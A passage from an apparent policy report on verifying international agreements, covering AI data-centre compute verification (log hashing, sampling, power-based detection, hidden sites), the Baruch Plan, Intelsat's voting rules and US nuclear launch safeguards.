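A later exercise, at a British weapons site in December 2010, went worse. This time Norway inspected, and the British hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were built. The inspectors could not judge whether someone might tamper with a seal or fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. The site and the task also differed from those in 2009, so the hosts' attitude may not fully explain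 the poor result. But even a well-designed instrument is of little use if inspectors don't know enough about its surroundings to rule out cheating.

During an American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the inspectors and hosts disagreed over equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors did not expect to have to justify how they authenticated equipment. The hosts wanted an equal say, in part because a botched test could make an honest state appear to be cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' requests intrusive, and when they refused, the hosts doubted that the inspectors were sincere about cooperating.

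These experiences led Norway and the United Kingdom to distinguish trust, a belief about another party's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. In 2009 the two teams became friendlier as they worked, which made the inspections easier, but inspectors who like their hosts can mistake trust for confidence. The two governments want inspections to produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other. By 2015 they had tested the device on real plutonium, but they still described it as a research tool.

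### Establishing what a data centre has done

Inspectors want to know what the chips in an AI data centre have computed, but the models, data and code are secret. The basic scheme for checking goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in which Shavit (2023) asked how a government could show that it had not trained a forbidden AI model without revealing the models it had trained.

The operator first declares its chips and where they are. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think inspectors could start doing this immediately (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). The declaration alone is not enough, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the same point about the self-reporting that several governments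 already require of AI developers.

Next, the operator keeps a log of the work. For each record, the inspectors receive only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents. The operator can keep its records secret, but cannot change them later without detection. In Shavit's design, software on the chips occasionally saves a copy of the model weights held in memory, and the operator keeps a transcript of the training that produced them, including the data and settings.

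Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose collecting the evidence outside the chips instead. Their devices would hash everything that enters or leaves the data centre. This would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the computation itself.

Inspectors then choose some of the hashes at random. The operator must send the records behind them to a small, isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks that the records match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. It can also test whether the computation broke any rule. Only the verdict leaves the cluster, so the cluster serves as an information barrier for software.

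Finally, the inspectors compare the work they have verified with what the chips could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that EU law presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. If the operator reports 20% utilisation instead, the report leaves out half of the operations performed.

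Power measurements could expose such a gap. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a classifier using only the electric current flowing into a chip distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models it had not seen. Training is harder to detect when an operator deliberately disguises it, for example by running it alongside declared work on otherwise idle capacity, than when the model is merely unfamiliar. The study therefore also tries a stricter check, which learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. An operator could try to corrupt that check by training a model while inspectors record the declared work as a reference.

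### How many records to check

Repeating all of a data centre's work would require another data centre of about the same size, so inspectors have to rely on a sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, one random check misses the violation with probability 1 − *p*, and *m* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of catching it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

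In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, an operator falsifies 0.1% of its records, and inspectors who check 3,200 records have a 96% chance of finding at least one false one. This holds whether the data centre has produced a million records or a billion, so sampling could work at very large sites. Smaller violations take more checks to catch. A 95% chance of detection requires about 300 checks if the violation fills 1% of the log and about 30,000 if it fills 0.01%.

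In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the penalty had to exceed 2 points when inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a violation. With a 96% chance, a penalty just above 1.04 points is enough.

But the formula covers only work that appears in the log. If an operator trains a model and leaves no record of it, no number of checks will find it, so the inspectors also have to count chips and account for the chips' time. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always reveals it. If it does so only half the time, 3,200 checks have an 80% chance of catching the violation.

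The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, and hardware sometimes malfunctions. If one accurate record in a thousand fails to reproduce, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one mismatch at a compliant data centre. Inspectors could ignore a few mismatches, but a cheat could then hide a small violation among them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing each mismatch to error or malice. Without an agreed procedure, a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and a real malfunction can be mistaken for cheating and end the treaty.

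Sampling can expose a forbidden training run after it has finished, but Shavit points out that people can then copy the model's weights undetectably, so inspectors would have to check often enough to catch a long run before it ends.

### Trusting the computer that checks

Re-running work on a trusted cluster raises the same fears as the warhead detector. The inspectors' government worries that the cluster will approve false records, and the operator worries that it will leak the model.

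One party can run an agreed program on its private data and use cryptography to prove to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data, as an article in Lawfare explains. These zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on trusted hardware, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies their computational overhead as the main obstacle. Trusted execution environments, protected areas inside a chip, are much faster. But they require both sides to trust the manufacturer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers can extract information from them by measuring their power use and timing. Chinese regulators who suspect Nvidia's chips of containing tracking functions are unlikely to accept Nvidia's assurance that a protected area is secure.

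Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. In their design, a simple optical splitter divides the light in the cable that carries hashes to the inspectors. The operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive but cannot change it. An operator could smuggle out results by hiding them in the timing of its network traffic or in packet fields that the sender can set freely, such as port numbers. Their design therefore retimes the packets and overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, so that neither side can choose them.

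The working draft applies a similar idea to the evaluation itself. Several processors from different sources would repeat each calculation and compare answers, so rigging one would not be enough. Its author thinks governments and companies would accept such a system only if it cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. Both designs still need people or cameras to guard the equipment, since one undisclosed cable would defeat them.

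### Hidden data centres

All of this applies to data centres that inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), argues that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 96% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of secret data centres, a cheat will build a secret data centre.

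In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the chance of finding such a site falls as the site gets smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres, so satellites can usually find it.

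| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The satellite evidence comes from one open-source classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records have similar limits, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest of these sites.

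Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if its owner deliberately hides it. They draw on figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. New chips are easier to control because very few companies can make them, so the main difficulty is tracing chips that have already been sold.

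How much this matters depends on what a treaty forbids. By the earlier formula, 10,000 chips can complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a month, and 1,000 chips can complete one of 10^24. One proposed treaty sets its limit at 10^24 operations. To enforce it, inspectors would have to find sites a tenth the size of those that satellites can reliably detect. Better algorithms will make the problem harder by reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model.

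Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones they studied. Whistleblowers could also help, although a small site employs fewer people who might talk. The exact size at which detection fails is therefore uncertain, but smaller sites are clearly harder to find.

### What is ready now

The main studies agree that most of the technology needs more work, but they differ on how much states could verify without that work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford study, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install special hardware in the data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The researchers doubt that states could ever check detailed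 rules for AI weapons as thoroughly.

The Oxford study gives a much more optimistic assessment of agreements to pool resources for a common goal, which it argues states could verify today. International institutions normally give their members enough information to see how the institutions use shared resources. This is encouraging for a joint AI project, but if the members also promise not to build the same system at home, checking that promise would again require them to search one another's data centres.

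Baker and colleagues find that states could set up whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering with relatively little preparation, although it is unclear how well these would work against loyal accomplices. They expect that cheats could get around monitoring devices on or near the chips until much more research is done. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They likewise report that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, as well as discussion with the authorities and companies that would have to accept them.

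Scher and Thiergart sound more confident. They agree that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

Scher and Thiergart differ from the Oxford study in how much access they assume a government will give foreign inspectors. They assume that governments badly want an agreement, in which case inspecting data centres in person can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues assume that the rules may have to cover data centres that do secret work for armies and intelligence agencies. A government would be unlikely to let a rival's inspectors examine those freely, so the technology has to be good enough to replace inspectors.

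The Oxford assumption is a better guide to relations between rivals in ordinary times, because governments have often refused inspectors. Scher and Thiergart's assumption would be more realistic after a disaster or a near miss. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to unusually quick cooperation.

The studies also differ in how small a violation they try to catch. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The Oxford study assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to monitor small sites too.

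Ansari's ratings of 20 methods for monitoring AI systems in use depend heavily on the opponent. Companies already run the basic technology for 15 of the methods, but Ansari rates none of them adequate against a capable state that operates the system and wants to cheat.

Tests against determined attackers have begun on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 article by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, describes a pilot that re-runs AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also reports that the startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and that the team publishes its results, including failures. Cankaya and colleagues want their design to work at much larger sites, with 100,000 chips or more.

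## Who owns the system and how votes are weighted

When inspectors find that somebody has cheated in a shared system, its members have to decide what to do about it. How they decide depends on who owns the system and how much each vote counts. In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international authority ownership of the most dangerous parts of atomic energy, but the plan had failed within a year. In 1964 the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, which owned a global network of communications satellites. Governments ran Intelsat until 2001.

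### One owner for atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In March, the consultants delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

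The consultants assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all uranium and other raw materials, run the mines and refineries, and have a monopoly on every activity with military applications. Countries could still build power stations under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb.

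Giving one body all the dangerous plants makes inspection easier. Any uranium plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was peaceful. This would avoid some of the transparency–security trade-off, although the Authority would still have to search for hidden plants and survey every country's uranium.

The plants also had to be built in some country. The consultants proposed spreading them among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the Authority collapsed and each host seized the plants on its soil, no country would be far ahead. This addresses the problem with the joint AI laboratory described earlier, whose host could keep nearly everything. But every host would then have a plant to seize, and would be closer to a bomb than if it had started from nothing.

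*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that, within a period of years, its plan would remove nearly everything that gave the United States its privileged position in atomic energy. The consultants argued that the American monopoly would disappear anyway, and that international control would only speed this up.

### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Before presenting it, Baruch changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry and put much more emphasis on punishment. The original had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

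In his speech of 14 June 1946 setting out *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), Baruch asked for penalties for possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property or interfering with its work. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all agreed, so any of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove this veto only for atomic violations.

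The argument was mainly about time. "The bomb does not wait upon debate", Baruch told the commission. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch was trying to prevent wrongful blocking, in which a guilty great power vetoes its own punishment. But without a veto, a country that is usually in the minority has to trust the majority to judge it fairly. The Soviet Union had good reason to expect to be in the minority. When the commission voted on its report that December, ten of the twelve members supported Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

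Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. Their argument is convincing for a country that openly seizes a reactor. But a voting rule might still have mattered for lesser offences that nobody would start a war over, such as obstructing the Authority's staff. By then it would have been hard to compromise, because Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital.

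### Who would disarm first

Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working and the members had agreed on punishments. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (Gromyko, 1946). It reversed the order: countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance, and the veto would remain.

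Whether the United States destroyed its bombs before or after controls began, one side would be exposed. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. If it destroyed its bombs first, it would have only a promise that controls would follow. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while the United States was still armed.

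Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet raw materials. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the United States wanted to see the Soviet Union's only two cards before deciding whether to keep playing. Those cards were American ignorance of Soviet uranium supplies and of Soviet scientific progress. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn after giving up little.

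Proceeding in small steps is a standard remedy for a commitment problem, but it works badly if the early steps require one side to give up much more than the other. In December 1945, the State Department showed the Soviets a looser plan that allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Baruch's version tied each American concession more closely to the progress of control.

Soviet diplomats did soften their position slightly. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center article by the historian David Holloway based on Stalin's papers, describes how one of the delegation's scientific advisers complained that Soviet policy seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

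In its draft findings, the commission rejected a ban alone as insufficient and called for one within a wider treaty on control. Gromyko cabled the draft findings to Moscow in a telegram that the Wilson Center dates to December 1946. The commission adopted its report at the end of that month, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Why the plan failed

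Holloway doubts that Stalin ever expected or wanted an agreement. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, but his account fits what Stalin did at the time.

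American support was weak too. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and some called it "the winning weapon". They also expected to keep their monopoly for many years, partly because they underestimated Soviet industry and thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them.

Some writers put more weight on the proposal itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that concludes the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. Even with clearer thinking in Washington, the Soviets would have seen inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States as a threat to their survival.

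If Stalin was going to build a bomb whatever the terms, we can learn little from the plan's failure about whether its voting rule or form of ownership was good. The failure is better evidence that a state with a decisive weapon will be reluctant to give it up, and that a rival about to acquire one will be reluctant to stop.

### A temporary bargain over satellites

In 1961 the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy committed it to building a global satellite system. Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, by law the next year as a private company that would build the system with other countries. COMSAT (1978) gives its founding date as 1 February 1963. Telephone and telegraph companies got half the shares and the public got the other half, and the US President appointed three of the fifteen directors.

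The allies signed a treaty in August 1964, only two years after the law. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) attributes this speed partly to the small number of negotiators. The United States avoided the UN because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote per country. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, which saved time but also strengthened their position.

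The treaty was only an interim agreement, so the allies could postpone their hardest disputes. It required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, after which the United States had to convene a conference. Any replacement had to protect the members' investments and give all of them a chance to influence policy.

Each member's quota determined its share of the costs and the satellites, as well as its votes. The negotiators based quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share.

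COMSAT held the American votes and also managed the system. It drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose most of the contractors and operated the satellites. The members' committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but it usually judged proposals that COMSAT had prepared.

### Counting the votes

Hadshar gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0%, which is more consistent with the other rules. When new members joined, the founders' quotas shrank in proportion, but newcomers could receive no more than 17% in total. The United States would therefore keep at least 83% of its original 61.0%, or about 50.6%. Hadshar puts this guaranteed minimum at 50.5%. With an initial share of 60.1%, the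 United States could have fallen just below half.

The committee made ordinary decisions by a simple majority of the votes cast. The United States could supply that majority alone, as long as members with another 8.5 percentage points of the vote attended the meeting.

Fourteen kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, charges and launches, required 12.5 points more than the largest member had. Under the original quotas, the United States was the largest member with 61 points, so these decisions required 73.5. The other members had 39 points between them and could pass nothing without the United States, but the United States also needed 12.5 points from them. Britain (8.4) and France (6.1) together had enough, but France and West Germany (also 6.1) fell just short. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States needed at least some European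 support.

If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for certain decisions about the satellites, budgets, contracts and launches needed for the initial global system. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, enough to help the United States overrule a united Europe. Britain alone was a tenth of a point short. The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

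The permanent agreement (INTELSAT, 1971) opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in 1973. Votes still depended mostly on use, but no member of the new Board of Governors could cast more than 40% of them. The other governors shared any excess equally. If there had been 20 governors and the American share would otherwise have been 52%, the other 19 would each have gained about 0.6 percentage points, a much larger proportional increase for a governor with 2% of the votes than for one with 10%.

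A substantive decision now needed the support of either four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held.

| Decision | Votes needed to pass it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1964 | A majority of the votes cast | The United States alone |
| Major, 1964 | The American votes plus 12.5 points | The United States alone, or others with more than 26.5 points, such as all the Europeans (30.5) |
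| Certain major decisions after 60 days, 1964 | The American votes plus 8.5 points | The United States alone, or others with more than 30.5 points, such as all the Europeans and Japan |
| Substantive, from 1973 | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors | Four or more governors with over a third of the votes |

The 1964 rows use the original quotas. The Europeans' position could get worse as newcomers joined, because the Europeans' quotas would shrink while the thresholds stayed the same. Once newcomers reached the 17% limit, those holding about three quarters of that share could give the United States the 12.5 points it needed, even if every other founding member objected. A minority can therefore lose its power to block without any change to the voting rule.

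The United States lost both its majority and its guaranteed veto under the 1973 rules. With 40% of the votes, it could stop any coalition from reaching two thirds, but if there were 20 governors, any 17 could overrule it. It needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision, and at least three with a combined share of about 26.7% of the votes to pass one by a two-thirds vote.

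Hadshar reports that members made most decisions under the interim agreement unanimously, so it is hard to say how much the voting weights mattered. Members may have agreed on most things, or those who knew they would lose may have seen no point in forcing a vote.

### Why the United States shared control

The United States could have built the system without partners. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before the treaty existed. But the government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. A system imposed on everyone else would have served neither purpose well. The United States also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory and to agree on radio frequencies in an international body where each country had one vote.

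American officials also wanted to prevent AT&T, which dominated American telephony, from building a private monopoly. AT&T was working on satellites in lower orbits that needed expensive ground stations, and most of its customers would have been in rich countries. Under Intelsat, the American government successfully pushed for satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which suited poorer countries and the American military better. Intelsat made this choice early, while the United States had most of the votes, so the United States could accept having less influence later.

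The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Joining gave them satellite service, a return on their investment, free use of inventions from joint contracts, and some say in how the system developed. When bids were otherwise comparable, COMSAT was supposed to distribute contracts roughly in proportion to the members' quotas.

They also had to believe that the United States would renegotiate. The interim agreement stayed in force until something replaced it, so the United States benefited from delay and, according to Hadshar, wanted the arrangement to last as long as possible. The members missed the treaty's January 1970 target for a permanent agreement by three years.

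They eventually got one, partly because everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. Unlike Fearon's declining state, the Europeans expected to bargain from greater strength later. A dominant member whose lead was growing could offer the same clause, but its partners would have much less reason to rely on it.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered all the inhabited continents by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

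Members gradually found alternatives. Countries launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic four years later. Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich countries saw less and less reason to support this arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less need to win over developing countries with satellites. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

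### Allies, rivals and coercion

Intelsat had very little authority over its members. It could refuse to connect a ground station, set charges that a member disliked, or suspend a member that did not pay. A member that lost a vote might lose a contract or pay too much for telephone calls, but it could still use cables, and nobody could use Intelsat to attack that member or disable its other equipment.

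The members' armed forces also built separate satellite systems for classified messages, and American export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain technical information from these military systems. The permanent agreement allowed Intelsat to provide specialised services, such as navigation, but not for military purposes.

Satellites had strategic value, because the rockets that launched them could also carry nuclear warheads and the Pentagon wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leading state will sometimes share decisions about an important technology with its allies. It is much weaker evidence that the leading state would accept a system that could be used against it, or that a rival would join one in which the leading state had 61% of the votes. Hadshar, who proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint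 AI project, acknowledges that military uses would make such a project harder and suggests limiting it to close allies.

Under the Baruch Plan, rivals would have shared control of a weapon, whereas Intelsat's members were mostly allies sharing a business. Because the two cases differ in both membership and stakes, comparing them alone cannot show which made more difference.

The switch owned by five states would combine the difficulties of both. If votes followed use, the state with two thirds of the data centres would have two thirds of the votes. Under a rule like the one from 1964, it could veto the shutdown of a runaway AI system on its own territory, where one is most likely to appear. Capping its votes at 40% and letting the other four states overrule it would remove its formal veto, but that state's police would still control access to the data centres. No Intelsat member ever had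 to decide whether to obey a vote that it thought endangered its security.

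## Nuclear command and weapons shared with allies

NATO's members came much closer to that decision. During the Cold War the United States kept nuclear weapons on its allies' territory, and a Soviet invasion would have forced the allies to decide, perhaps within hours, whether they wanted anyone to use them. Unlike Intelsat, whose members fixed their votes to a tenth of a percentage point, NATO never agreed on how to count votes on nuclear use, or on whether to vote at all. This was partly because of how the United States controls its own weapons.

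### Always and never

The US Air Force calls the two halves of the always/never dilemma "positive control" and "nuclear surety." Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about land-based missiles, defines positive control as being able to launch on the president's order whatever the obstacles, and nuclear surety as being able to prevent any other launch. A failure of positive control results in wrongful blocking, and a failure of surety results in wrongful use.

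It is easy to make a bomb very unlikely to go off by mistake by storing it in pieces in a guarded warehouse, or to keep it nearly always ready by letting any pilot arm it, but it is harder to do both. In the 1940s the United States put safety ahead of readiness. Its bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off, and President Truman kept them with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the armed forces. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report on American launch authority, notes that the Air Force's bomber command then expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it needed two hours. Bombs had to be kept near their aircraft to leave that quickly, so they had to be protected by procedures and by the weapons' own design rather than by distance.

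American designers eventually settled on three conditions for a detonation. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, calls them authorisation, environment and intent. The national leadership must have authorised the weapon's use. The weapon must have sensed the physical conditions of real use, such as those of a missile's flight. And the officer in charge of the aircraft, ship or unit must have given an unmistakable command. A warhead that burns in a crash should therefore not explode, because nobody has ordered its use and it has not been through a normal flight.

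### The two-person rule

The simplest safeguard against a rogue officer is to require two officers to launch a missile. Officers in underground launch centres control Minuteman missiles, which are American intercontinental missiles kept in silos. Each centre has a crew of two, and both must turn a key at the same moment to launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a centre where the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both at once.

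This protects against an officer who is disturbed, bribed or mistaken. It protects much less against mistakes that both officers would make for the same reason. A forged order that fools one will probably fool the other, since both have the same training and see the same message.

People also check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking. If each of five people has a one in ten chance of missing an error, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But in 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists the people who could have caught the error. The handlers worked from an outdated schedule, the ground crew did not look through the glass panels that showed which warheads were real, the control centre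 did not check the identification numbers, and the navigator did not inspect the wing that carried the live missiles.

The two-person rule makes wrongful blocking more likely, because either officer can keep the centre from acting by refusing or freezing. The Air Force tries to limit this by screening its crews. Wiese says it screens for people who might not turn their keys when ordered to, as well as people who might launch without an order.

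### Coded locks

Two officers, or even a whole unit, can still conspire. A permissive action link guards against this by locking the weapon with a code held elsewhere, so a crew with the weapon, the aircraft and both keys still cannot arm the weapon until headquarters sends the code. The lock also delays thieves or mutinous troops who seize a weapon, although, as Narang observed, it does not stop them for good.

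The drawback is that the weapons cannot be used unless the code arrives. An attack that destroys the headquarters or cuts communications could leave them undamaged but useless. From the late 1970s, American planners worried about a Soviet strike that would do this by killing the leadership.

Britain has made a different choice for its missile submarines. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, safes on board hold the material the officers need to arm the missiles and a letter from the prime minister on when to use them. If the officers agree, they can fire. This arrangement makes it harder for an enemy to prevent British retaliation by destroying London, but it relies much more on the judgement and honesty of a few officers.

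### Two votes from five crews

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres. When an order arrives, each crew checks that it is authentic, unlocks the missiles with codes from the order, and turns its keys at the appointed time. Turning the keys sends a launch vote, and the missiles need votes from two centres to launch. An airborne command post can also supply a vote.

One crew therefore cannot launch on its own, even if both its officers want to. A wrongful launch would take at least four officers in two centres, as well as the codes.

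Without spare crews, requiring a second vote could easily have made wrongful blocking much more common. Suppose each crew independently has a 10% chance of failing to vote. With only two crews and both votes required, a proper order would fail 19% of the time. With five crews and any two votes sufficient, it would fail only about 0.05% of the time, because at least four crews would have to fail. The spare crews add some danger of wrongful use, since ten pairs of crews could conspire instead of one.

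A crew can also try to inhibit a launch, which lets honest officers interfere with a rogue centre. But a rogue centre could use the same power to block a proper order, so several centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, as Wiese explains.

The arrangement gives crews very little power to stop a launch. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the squadron's ten officers could refuse to act and the missiles would still launch, if the other four made up two complete crews. Four officers could prevent the launch if each sat in a different centre, because each would block that centre's vote, but the airborne command post might then supply the missing vote. The crews also vote only on whether they have received a valid order, not on whether a launch is wise.

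### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a prominent critic of American nuclear policy, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros. According to Blair, commanders worried more that a lock would stop them from launching in a war than that someone would launch without authorisation, and the launch checklist required crews to make sure that the dials showed only zeros. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

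The two accounts contradict each other. Blair had worked with the equipment and the Air Force has the records, but outsiders cannot check either account. If Blair was right, for years the missiles had a lock that gave almost no protection.

Less disputed evidence shows that operators sometimes treat a safeguard as an obstacle. The airmen who loaded the wrong missiles in 2007 had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, cites an observer at a 1968 exercise who saw staff officers trying to word their requests for nuclear weapons so that the situation would look desperate enough for political leaders to agree. None of these people needed bad intentions to act this way, because their superiors expected them to be ready to act and the safeguard slowed them down. Anyone who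 relies on a lock therefore has to check both whether its operators have installed it and how they have set it.

### One person decides

A launch requires many people. The president contacts a command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon, and gives a code to prove their identity. The staff turn the order into a short encrypted message, which they could send within a minute. Launch crews across the country check the message against codes in their safes. Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the message arrives, and nobody can recall them after launch.

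The decision belongs to the president alone. The law does not require the president to consult anyone, and Knight-Boyle notes that the order would be valid even if every adviser in the room objected.

This power, called sole authority, began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that his officers must not release a third bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". In 1948, when the military wanted custody of the bombs, Truman refused to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy that September.

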